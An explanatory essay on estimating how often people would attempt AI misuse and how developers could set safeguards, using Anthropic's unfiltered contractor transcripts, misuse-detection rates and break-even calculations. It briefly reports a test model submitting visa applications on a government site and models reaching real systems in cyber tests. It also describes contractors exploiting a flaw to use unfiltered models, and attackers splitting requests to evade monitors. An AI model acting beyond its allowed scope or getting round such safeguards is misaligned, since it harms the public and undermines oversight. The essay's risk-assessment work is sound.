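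Developers already share some information. Anthropic says that, where appropriate, it gives authorities and other companies intelligence about the operations it disrupts. Guru and colleagues also gave some of their results to Verizon for its annual report on data breaches. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced in 2025 that its member companies had agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. Sharing helps companies block particular attackers, but a warning about one group doesn't help anyone estimate how many others there are.

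The United States government has begun to require reports from developers on a different problem, security incidents involving their own models, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) revealed the requirement in October, in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. One of Anthropic's test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public government website. The White House statement specified no penalties for companies that fail to report.

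External auditors could fill part of the gap. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that on December 3 the administration's AI task force and company leaders set deadlines for four goals of a nonbinding accord, including hiring external safety auditors by the end of the month. An auditor who could read a developer's misuse files might check how the developer counts attackers and publish a range without exposing any individual case. The auditor would need access to users' conversations, which companies have privacy reasons to limit.

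For now, an assessor outside government can get a rough figure for common cybercrimes from police records and security companies. For biological attacks, the best available figures are wide ranges like Righetti's. These can still be good enough, depending on the decision. The next table compares his ranges for biology PhDs and science graduates with the break-even prevalences from the earlier example, in which a restriction costs $100 million a year for each tier. All figures are attackers per million people a year:

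| | Righetti's 90% range | Break-even if a success costs $100 billion | Break-even if a success costs $4.4 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists, using his range for PhDs | 0.03 to 3 | 0.42 | 0.0095 |
| Novices, using his range for science graduates | 0.003 to 0.3 | 0.028 | 0.0006 |

His estimates imply a figure of $4.4 trillion for an epidemic. At that figure, both ranges lie above the break-even prevalence, so the assessor can recommend the restrictions without secret evidence. If the figure is $100 billion, both ranges include the break-even prevalence, and the assessor would need to know more about how many people try. Intelligence services and AI developers hold much of that evidence.

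## How precisely a rare intent can be estimated

If a developer watches n people for a year and none of them attempts a given harm, the intent prevalence is probably below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who read that an operation has had no complications so far.

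The derivation takes two lines. If each person attacks with probability p, independently of the others, then:

*chance of no attacks among n people = (1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np)*

*e^(−np) = 0.05 when np = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, so p ≈ 3/n*

If the prevalence were above 3/n, the chance of seeing no attacks would have been less than 5%, so 3/n is an upper bound with 95% confidence. *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (Cook, 2010) gives the example of a proofreader who finds no typos in 20 pages and can conclude that fewer than 15% of pages have one. After 200 clean pages, the bound falls to 1.5%.

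Halving the bound takes twice as many cases, so the rule requires a very large sample when the behaviour is very rare. To show that fewer than 1 in 10 million people would attempt a harm in a given year, a developer would have to watch 30 million people for a year and notice every attempt.

### Eleven months without filters

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed a mistake that works as a small natural experiment. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 people had this unfiltered access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors could not have screened out even an attacker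 with a basic technical background.

The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the record of what they would have flagged, so Anthropic had to go back to the transcripts. It had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent in that period for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

| Origin of the flagged transcripts | Number | Read by staff |
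|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | Not part of the reported sample |
| Red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful answers | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | All 62 |

The staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either a harmless or a harmful purpose.

If none of the 50,000 contractors attempted misuse, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 60 per million. This bound is low enough to cast doubt on the highest answers in Righetti's expert survey, which put the rate among biology PhDs at 100 per million. But the bound is still 20 times the top of Righetti's own range for PhDs, and 60 times the 1 per million that Bostrom finds plausible for people who want mass destruction.

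Intent prevalence is a share of people, so the sample size is the number of people, not the 133 million exchanges. The average contractor took part in about 2,700 exchanges, and someone with no wish to hurt anyone will send 2,700 harmless messages for the same reason each time. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the rule to exchanges, which would give a much tighter bound of 1 in 44 million.

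Even 50,000 is a generous sample size for estimating an annual rate, because contractors often stay for less than a year. If they stayed three months on average, Anthropic observed the equivalent of 12,500 people for a year, and the bound weakens to about 1 in 4,200.

### What the review could have missed

These bounds also assume that the review would have caught every attempt. If it would have caught only one in ten, the effective sample shrinks from 50,000 people to 5,000, and the original bound weakens from 1 in 17,000 to 1 in 1,700.

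Detection rates for AI misuse are hard to measure because nobody has a complete list of the misuse. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes a method in which Claude rates the safety of each conversation right after responding. It flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they leave out any misuse that both miss. The method has also revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods did not find, so earlier counts were too low.

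A search can also miss cases because it leaves out some of the relevant records. When Anthropic looked for cases in which its models had reached real systems during cybersecurity tests, its first search missed a set of transcripts containing one of the four incidents the company eventually found. Those incidents concerned model behaviour, but a search for human attackers could have the same kind of gap.

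The red-teaming transcripts are the weakest part of the contractor review. Anthropic acknowledges that, before April 2026, an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Such a person's requests would have looked like ordinary work. Staff read 30 of the 378 transcripts and found no genuine attempts, which leaves a 95% upper bound of 34 among the 378. If 34 different people had made such attempts, that would be about 1 in 1,500 contractors. Nothing suggests that the true number is nearly that high, but reading the other 348 transcripts would have been an easy way to tighten the bound.

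Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the document, one reason is that meaningful help with a biological weapon would take repeated use over weeks. This is a good reason to think the contractors did little harm, but it is weaker evidence about intent, since someone could ask a few dangerous questions, get poor answers and give up.

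Watching more people also produces more false alarms. Zhang and colleagues report their detection rates at a false-positive rate of 1%. Suppose a developer used such a detector on 30 million people who had one conversation each, and 1 in 10 million of them was an attacker. The detector would flag about 300,000 innocent conversations and at most three from attackers. A stricter threshold would flag fewer innocent conversations but miss more attackers, which would weaken the bound again.

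### How many cases a useful estimate needs

An upper bound can show that intent is rare enough to ignore, but many decisions need a lower limit too, and for that somebody has to find actual attackers. The next table assumes that the true prevalence is 1 in 10 million a year, that the developer detects everyone, and that the number of cases happens to match the average:

| People watched for a year | Attackers found | 95% range for the prevalence |
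|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1 | 1 in 395 million to 1 in 1.8 million |
| 100 million | 10 | 1 in 21 million to 1 in 5.4 million |
| 1 billion | 100 | 1 in 12 million to 1 in 8.2 million |

One case leaves a range of more than 200-fold. With ten cases, the top of the range is still nearly four times the bottom.

Intent is even harder to estimate in small skill tiers, because there may not be enough people to watch. In the earlier two-tier example, a restriction on specialists was not worth imposing if fewer than 1 in 2.4 million would attack. To establish this with the rule of three, a developer would have to watch all 30,000 specialists for 240 years and see no attempts. For the 50 million novices, whose break-even prevalence was 1 in 36 million, a little over two years would be enough.

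Using the upper bound as the estimate, to be on the safe side, distorts comparisons between tiers. If the assessor has watched everyone in a tier for a year, a prevalence of 3/n means three attackers in that tier, whatever its size. That is nearly the same as assuming one determined attacker per tier, and it likewise makes specialists seem far more likely to attack than novices only because there are fewer of them. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes a similar criticism of the rule in medicine. Comparisons become inconsistent when analysts use the rule for some risks and other methods for the rest, and multiplying several upper bounds makes the result even more pessimistic.

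*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, by Winkler, Smith and Fryback, discusses the alternative, which is to combine the observation with what people already had reason to believe. Righetti's range for PhDs, 0.03 to 3 per million, can serve as an example of such a prior belief. If the true rate were 3 per million, the chance of seeing no attempt among 50,000 people would be 86%. If it were 0.03 per million, the chance would be 99.9%. Seeing none therefore favours the low figure only slightly, and anyone who accepted his range before the contractor review should hold almost the same range after it.

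### Which way the errors push

More data would narrow the statistical range, but it would not correct for the ways in which the people a developer observes differ from the people it is worried about:

| Source of error | Effect on the estimate of intent |
|---|---|
| Attackers hide what they are doing | Too low |
| Safeguards discourage people from trying | Too low for a system without those safeguards |
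| The observed group differs from the tier | Too low or too high |
| People try only once success looks possible | Too low for a more capable system |
| One attack inspires others | Too low in quiet years, too high during a wave |

Attackers can hide their purpose by dividing a project into requests that each look harmless. Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly to recognise such patterns. In another incident on the contractor platforms, a few workers exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which they could use without the biological filters for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip. The workers may have had no interest in weapons, but the incident shows that a developer can miss deliberate rule-breaking even among people whose employers it pays.

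Deterrence affects the contractor figures too. The filters were off, but a contractor who assumed they were on, or who expected a supervisor to read the conversation, had a good reason not to ask for anything dangerous. A low count of attempts under these conditions is relevant to a developer that plans to keep its safeguards, but it would be a mistake to cite it as evidence that the safeguards are unnecessary, because some of the people they deter might try if they were removed.

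The contractors are also an unusual group. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes their work as choosing between answers, evaluating safety and testing the model with hostile requests. Paid workers whose employer knows who they are are probably less likely than anonymous users to attempt a crime with the model, which would make the estimate too low. But an attacker who wanted unfiltered access had a reason to apply for the job, which would make the estimate too high. The size of both effects is unknown, and the 50,000 workers don't correspond to any one skill tier.

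The effect of better prospects of success may matter most for AI, because each new model can change what looks feasible. In its August report, Anthropic gives rough odds for novel biological weapons, which it expects only well-resourced groups to attempt. It estimates a 1% to 10% chance that a given group tries, a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon, deliberately or by accident. The blogger Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that a large state would be much more likely to try if it believed it could succeed. Zvi also expects people to be slow to act on a new possibility, so there may be no attempt until well after AI has made such an attack feasible for some people.

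If Zvi is right, the absence of attempts so far is weak evidence about intent. People with the intent have little reason to act before the system is good enough, and for some time afterwards they may not have noticed that they can. Anthropic's overall estimates for this threat run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, a 400-fold range. Uncertainty about whether a group would try accounts for a factor of ten in that range.

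Copycat attacks also undermine the rule of three, because the rule assumes that people decide independently. If attempts come only in waves, one year in ten as in the earlier example, a developer that watches for one year will probably see nothing, whether it watches 30 million people or a billion. It would have to watch for 29 years to have a 95% chance that the period includes a wave.

Reviewers can also err in the other direction, for instance by mistaking a curious student or a legitimate virologist for an attacker. But when a review finds no attempts, such mistakes can't have inflated the count. The remaining errors mostly make intent look rarer than it is, so an assessor who starts from a count of zero should widen the range upwards more than downwards.

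### Software flaws, where attacks are common

Software security shows what assessors can do when attacks are frequent. Companies have far more known flaws in their software than they can fix at once, and they use two scoring systems to decide where to start. FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains both.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10, based on how easily someone could exploit it and how much damage they could do. Like an assessment of conditional risk, the base score leaves out how likely anyone is to try. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit the flaw in the next 30 days. It bases this estimate on records of past attacks and on features of each flaw, such as whether someone has published code that exploits it.

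FIRST compares the two by coverage and efficiency. Coverage is the share of exploited flaws that a company would have fixed by following a given rule, and efficiency is the share of its fixes that went to flaws attackers really exploited. FIRST's published comparison uses scores from October 1, 2023 and the attacks its data partners observed over the following 30 days:

| Rule | Share of all flaws to fix | Coverage | Efficiency |
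|---|---|---|---|
| Fix everything with a CVSS score of 7 or more | 57.4% | 82.2% | 4.0% |
| Fix everything with an EPSS probability of 10% or more | 2.7% | 63.2% | 65.2% |

If a company had followed the severity rule, 96% of its fixes would have been for flaws that nobody was seen exploiting that month. The EPSS rule required only about 5% as many fixes but missed 37% of the exploited flaws, compared with 18% for the severity rule. A company that can't tolerate that many misses can lower the EPSS threshold and fix more flaws, or fix the most severe flaws however unlikely they are to be exploited. The comparison used the third version of EPSS, which FIRST replaced with a fourth in March 2025.

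EPSS works because attackers exploit so many flaws. In that month, they exploited about 3,900 of the 139,000 in the comparison. This gives the model thousands of examples to learn from, and if attackers change their habits, its errors show up within weeks. A developer could build something similar for common kinds of AI misuse, such as phishing or password theft, because it often bans accounts for them.

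Even in software, the method is limited by what gets observed. EPSS scores only flaws already listed in the public catalogue, so it doesn't cover a flaw that only an attacker knows about. If a state agency quietly exploits a flaw against a single target, the sensors that supply the data may never record the attack.

There are almost no deliberate epidemics to learn from, and there is no quick way to discover that a forecast was wrong. By the rule of three, ruling out even Righetti's estimate of 1.05% a year with an AI coach would take about 286 years without an epidemic. The attackers and the AI systems would also have to stay the same throughout that period.

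## Designs that combine the two assumptions

Estimates of rare intent will stay imprecise for a long time, but developers still have to decide whether to release models. Four designs let an assessor test against a determined attacker while accounting for how many people would attempt misuse. They differ mainly in where in the assessment they use the attempt rate.

### Test first, count attackers second

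In a two-stage design, testers first assume a determined attacker and measure how much the model would help them. If the help crosses a threshold, the developer estimates how many people would attempt the harm and uses that estimate to decide how strong the safeguards should be and who gets access. The developer needs a rule that connects the estimate to these decisions.

Developers have built much more of the first stage than the second. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind write that a developer can argue a model is safe from misuse by showing either that it lacks the ability to cause severe harm or that testers have attacked its safeguards and found them strong enough. They add that such testing shows how hard it is to reach a dangerous ability, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research. Part of what is missing is an estimate of how often people attempt misuse.

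Anthropic's February 2026 assessment of known chemical and biological weapons comes somewhat closer to combining the two assumptions. Anthropic considers attackers who are individuals or small groups with modest resources and who want to commit mass murder. It prioritizes pathogens that could cause a pandemic over chemical weapons, partly because a chemical catastrophe would probably take many smaller attacks, which would give someone a chance to notice.

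The capability test was the two-day planning trial that led Anthropic to apply stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4. Participants with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, 1.7 times the 25% scored by those with only the internet. This was well below the threshold of 2.8, and Anthropic kept its basic safeguards for Sonnet 4.

An assumption about attackers' persistence then shaped the stronger safeguards. Anthropic expects a non-expert's project to last months and require help with dozens of questions, so it worries most about jailbreaks that work on almost any question without making the answers worse. It pays outsiders up to $45,000 for finding one, and an average of more than 100 people a month have taken part. They stand in for a determined attacker, although they work on only eight set questions and risk nothing by failing. As of February, the company knew of no such jailbreak made public since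 May 2025, but the ones it found privately took longer to fix than it had hoped.

Zvi doubts that attackers need months of help. Someone may be stuck at a single point, and one good conversation could get them past it. Anthropic concedes that it can't be confident about this.

Anthropic accounts for the number of attackers only loosely, by arguing that even rare attempts would do substantial expected harm, citing Righetti's study, and listing a change in the number of potential attackers as a reason to revisit the assessment. It says it is uncertain about who the attackers are, how skilled they are, how much hands-on laboratory experience matters, and how well its test tasks represent the real ones. It concludes that its models' contribution to catastrophic risk is "very low but not negligible".

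That verdict of "very low" is difficult to use in the second stage. Anthropic says its scaling policy aims to make sure that the benefits of its models exceed their costs, but nobody can subtract a verbal rating from a benefit. Readers also can't work out how many more attackers it would take to raise the rating from "very low" to "low".

According to The Next Web, Anthropic in August raised its rating of the risk its models posed in February to "low", because the original assessment had overlooked the platforms where contractors used models without filters. Readers can't tell from the new rating whether the estimated probability doubled or rose tenfold.

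For novel weapons, the August report gave separate odds that a well-resourced group tries, succeeds and then uses the weapon. Multiplied together, they come to between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per decade. The overall estimate Zvi quotes, 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50, is ten times higher at both ends, as one would expect with about ten such groups. Zvi asks how many groups there are. The overall estimate is proportional to that number, so stating it explicitly would let a government with better information replace ten with three or thirty.

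The August report also changed the first-stage threshold for novel weapons from AI that could "significantly help" such groups to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. As The Next Web notes, Anthropic says its models may give these groups significant uplift without meeting the new threshold. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1, the company again concluded that its model did not meet the threshold, relying heavily on the judgement of a few experts. In a strict two-stage design, the developer would never count attackers for a model below the threshold.

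The first stage can therefore decide the outcome by itself, and its result can depend on how it measures uplift. In the earlier two-tier example, a threshold of 2.8 times would catch the novices, whose chance of success rises tenfold, but miss the specialists, whose chance only doubles. A threshold of a one-percentage-point increase would do the reverse. Anthropic's ratio might behave differently because it compares scores for written plans, not chances of success. A developer can reduce this problem by setting the first threshold low and leaving most of the screening to the second stage.

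People who prefer to assume a determined attacker object that the second stage lets a company test honestly and then dismiss the result with a convenient guess about intent. Those who prefer weighting by intent object that companies hardly carry out the second stage in practice, so they still guess about intent but don't write the guess down. Anthropic's February report supports the second objection better than the first, since the company used its uncertainty to justify more protection.

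### The worst case within a plausible range

An assessor who distrusts any single estimate of intent can apply Brown and Cox's rule for choosing a defence to a range of plausible values. Statisticians call the general rule gamma-minimax. Gamma is a set of probability distributions, each of them a possible description of the uncertain quantity:

*choose the option whose highest expected loss, across all distributions in gamma, is lowest*

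If gamma contains a single distribution, this is ordinary expected value. If it contains every conceivable distribution, the rule turns into maximin.

The restriction on specialists in the two-tier example shows the difference it makes. With Righetti's figures for biology PhDs, it prevents $72 million of harm a year at his central estimate of intent, $720 million at the top of his range, and $8 billion if one determined attacker is certain to try:

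| Annual cost of the restriction | Central estimate | Worst case in the range | One determined attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict |
| $100 million | Leave open | Restrict | Restrict |
| $1 billion | Leave open | Leave open | Restrict |
| $10 billion | Leave open | Leave open | Leave open |

More attackers make every option worse, so the worst case is always at the top of the range, and the assessor needs only that figure. For novices, the top of Righetti's range for science graduates is 0.3 per million, or 15 attempts a year among 50 million people. At that rate, the restriction on novices would prevent $1.08 billion of harm, compared with $72 million if the assessor assumed one determined attacker. Compared with assuming worst-case motivation, using the range makes the assessor less cautious about specialists and more cautious about novices.

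Attackers also differ in what they want, and a range for the number of attackers doesn't capture this. Game theorists model it with security games, in which the defender commits to a plan, attackers observe it, and each type of attacker picks the target that best suits its aims. Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program based on such games in 2007 to randomise checkpoints and dog patrols.

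Suppose a developer has to divide its protection between two kinds of misuse. Without protection, an attempt at mass killing does $10 billion of expected damage and an attempt at extortion does $1 billion. Protecting one completely leaves the other open, and partial protection stops a matching share of attempts. Zealots choose whichever attack would do more damage, while extortionists always choose extortion because mass killing doesn't pay. The table gives the average damage per attempt:

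| Zealots among the attackers | All protection against extortion | 91% against mass killing, 9% against extortion |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0.2 billion | $0.91 billion |
| 5% | $0.5 billion | $0.91 billion |
| 20% | $2 billion | $0.91 billion |

An assessor who assumes that every attacker is a zealot chooses the second plan. If the evidence puts zealots at 2% to 5% of attackers, the first plan has the better worst case, but if the range extends to 20%, the second does. The developer needs to know only whether zealots make up more than about 9% of attackers, which doesn't require knowing how many attackers there are.

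Both versions depend on where the range stops. Righetti's 90% range leaves out the highest 5% of possibilities. If his uncertainty about PhDs follows a lognormal distribution, that 5% accounts for about 40% of the expected attempts. The distribution's long upper tail also raises the average to about 0.8 attackers per million, well above the central estimate of 0.3. An assessor who weights by intent should use the average, and would then adopt the $100 million restriction too.

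Forecasts of outcomes can help check the range. If the prevalence of intent were at the top of Righetti's range in every tier, the annual chance of a deliberate epidemic without AI would be about 1.5%. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a median of 0.3% for human-caused epidemics, and its top generalist forecasters gave similar answers. The survey's definition required a higher death toll than Righetti's, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that the top of his range is high enough to be cautious.

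A defender of worst-case motivation can reply that catastrophes come from attackers outside the range. An analyst in the early 1990s might well have left out a wealthy sect with its own sarin programme. The opposite objection is that whoever sets the top of the range makes the decision, and that a nervous committee will keep raising the top until the range has no effect. Fixing the range before the capability tests and publishing the reasons for both ends would at least stop people from adjusting it to suit the result.

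### Publish the number that would change the decision

A developer without good evidence about intent can publish the break-even prevalence and let people with better evidence judge whether the real figure is higher. An intelligence service, for example, could answer "above", "below" or "can't tell" without exposing an informant or a case.

The question is best posed as a number of attempts a year. Few officials could say whether more than 1 in 36 million novices would attack. That rate is equivalent to 1.4 attempts a year, and a counterterrorism service might know whether novices make more than one or two.

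Sometimes a developer can decide from the published estimate without the secret evidence. Righetti values the expected harm that an AI coach adds through epidemics at about $100 billion a year. A safeguard that costs $1 billion a year and prevents 80% of this harm would break even if attempts were 80 times rarer than he assumes. The low end of his range for each tier is a tenth of his central estimate, so the developer can adopt the safeguard. If it cost $20 billion a year, attempts would have to be only four times rarer to reverse the decision, and classified evidence on how often they occur would be worth having.

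A developer can also state the break-even point as a probability of disaster. Anthropic cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion. At that cost, a $1 billion safeguard pays for itself if it lowers the annual chance of a comparable pandemic by 1 in 16,000. This version doesn't require a separate figure for attempts, but it is harder for a police or intelligence service to check because nobody keeps records of near-miss pandemics.

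Jackson and colleagues argue that thresholds for cyber risk should be quantitative even when the numbers are uncertain, so that developers know when they are getting close. A published break-even rate has this advantage. If the break-even rate is two attempts a year and investigators raise their estimate from 0.5 to 1.5, everyone can see that the decision may soon change, which they could not see from a verdict of "very low".

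The developer still chooses the inputs and has a stake in them. Doubling the stated cost of the restriction on specialists and halving the stated harm raises the break-even prevalence fourfold, from 1 in 2.4 million to 1 in 600,000. The cost and harm figures are an improvement on a hidden estimate of intent because an outside economist can challenge them without a security clearance, but only if the developer publishes them with the result.

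A British intelligence service knows mostly about Britain, while the break-even rate covers users everywhere. The restriction on specialists breaks even at one attempt every 80 years, and no service can tell from its files whether the true rate is one every 50 years or one every 200. Repeated answers also reveal more than a single one. If a service says "above" for one attempt a year and "below" for two, an attacker learns roughly how many cases the service knows about.

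Someone who would rather assume the worst will still see an answer of "below" as an estimate of intent, made by officials whom nobody can cross-examine. Someone who favours weighting may worry more that the service will never reply, leaving the developer with a published number and a decision still to make. The report should therefore state in advance what the developer will do if no answer comes.

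### Separate rules for tiers and releases

The last design applies worst-case assumptions to some decisions and weights by intent in others. The developer asks whether it can see how people use the model, whether it can cut off access, and whether it would notice harm before the harm grew too large. If all three answers are yes, the developer weights by intent and corrects its estimate as cases of misuse come in. Otherwise, it plans for the largest number of attackers that could plausibly appear while the model is still in use.

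Open weights fail the first two tests. The developer would also lack the kind of records behind Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), so it couldn't use them to improve its estimate of intent.

A developer may host a model without monitoring its use, though. In February, Anthropic said that for biology it had given lower priority to offline monitoring, in which slower, more thorough classifiers check conversations afterwards, because the results weren't useful enough to act on. The contractor traffic had even less oversight. The more lenient rule should cover only the traffic that a developer monitors.

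A hosted model can also become open through theft. Anthropic believes its security would stop most attackers, but does not claim this for sophisticated insiders or state-backed attackers. Suppose a model's expected lifetime harm is $5 billion with open weights and $500 million as a hosted service. A 2% chance that someone steals and publishes the weights adds close to $100 million, or nearly a fifth, to the expected harm from hosting it.

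A developer may also be able to withdraw a model but not undo the harm. Banning a phishing gang protects most of its potential victims from that account, but banning a user who has already released a virus achieves very little. Anthropic's lower priority for chemical weapons follows a similar logic. A developer should therefore be more cautious about epidemics than about phishing, even on a model it hosts.

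Rules can also vary by skill tier. Novices are numerous, and some leave records that an assessor can count. Well-resourced groups are few, so it makes more sense to estimate the chance that each one tries, as Anthropic did in August. This approach is weakest at the boundary between tiers, because a novice who studies for three years or joins a better-equipped group moves into a tier with a different rule. A developer that assesses the tiers separately may not count that person in either.

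Supporters of open models object that a strict rule for open weights blocks useful research even when an equally capable model is already available for download. In that case, the rule should apply only to the harm the new release would add. Other critics object that a lenient rule for hosted models tempts developers to call a model monitored just because they could read the conversations. Outside auditors could check whether developers actually monitor conversations much more easily than they could check an estimate of intent.

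### What the law requires on likelihood

The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

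The estimate can be a number or a word. The code's examples include a score such as "moderate", a grid that pairs "unlikely" with "high" impact, and a grid with percentages and sums in euros. The code doesn't require a separate figure for how many people would attempt the harm. Developers use tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and those tiers don't have to include risk estimates. A signatory can therefore estimate probability, as the code requires, without letting the estimate affect its decision.

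California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, is more precise about severity than about likelihood. It covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must publish how they assess whether a model has capabilities that could pose such a risk, and must summarise their assessments when they release a model. The law sets no minimum probability and doesn't require developers to estimate attempt rates, but it is hard to judge whether a risk is foreseeable without some idea of who might attempt to cause such harm.

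New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, largely follows California's law. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed keeping California's definition for rules on developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

These laws allow all four designs but require none of them. A developer that assumes one determined attacker and describes the probability as "low" could probably satisfy the European code. A regulator that wanted more could ask for the break-even attempt rate, which a developer can calculate without secret files.

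### Which design for which decision

| Decision | Suitable design | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards against phishing or fraud on a hosted model | Two stages | Attacks are common enough to count, and errors show up quickly |
| Safeguards against epidemics on a hosted model | Worst case within a range | There are few cases to count, and a ban comes too late |
| A costly restriction that the public evidence can't settle | Break-even reporting | Someone with secret evidence may know the answer |
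| Publishing a model's weights | Separate rule for irreversible releases | The developer can't respond to a rise in attacks |

A developer can also use the designs in sequence. It first tests the model against a determined attacker, then calculates the break-even prevalence and compares it with the range of plausible prevalences. If the whole range lies above or below the break-even value, the developer can decide at once. If not, it asks an intelligence service, and if it gets no answer, it uses a rule based on whether it could reverse the release.

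In the two-tier example, the break-even prevalence for novices lies inside the plausible range, so the developer would ask whether novices make more than 1.4 attempts a year. If nobody knew, it would keep the weights private. On its own service, it could start with the $100 million restriction and loosen it if well-monitored use showed fewer than 1.4 attempts a year. Starting without the restriction would be reasonable only if the developer could detect and stop the harm early, and it could not do that with an epidemic.
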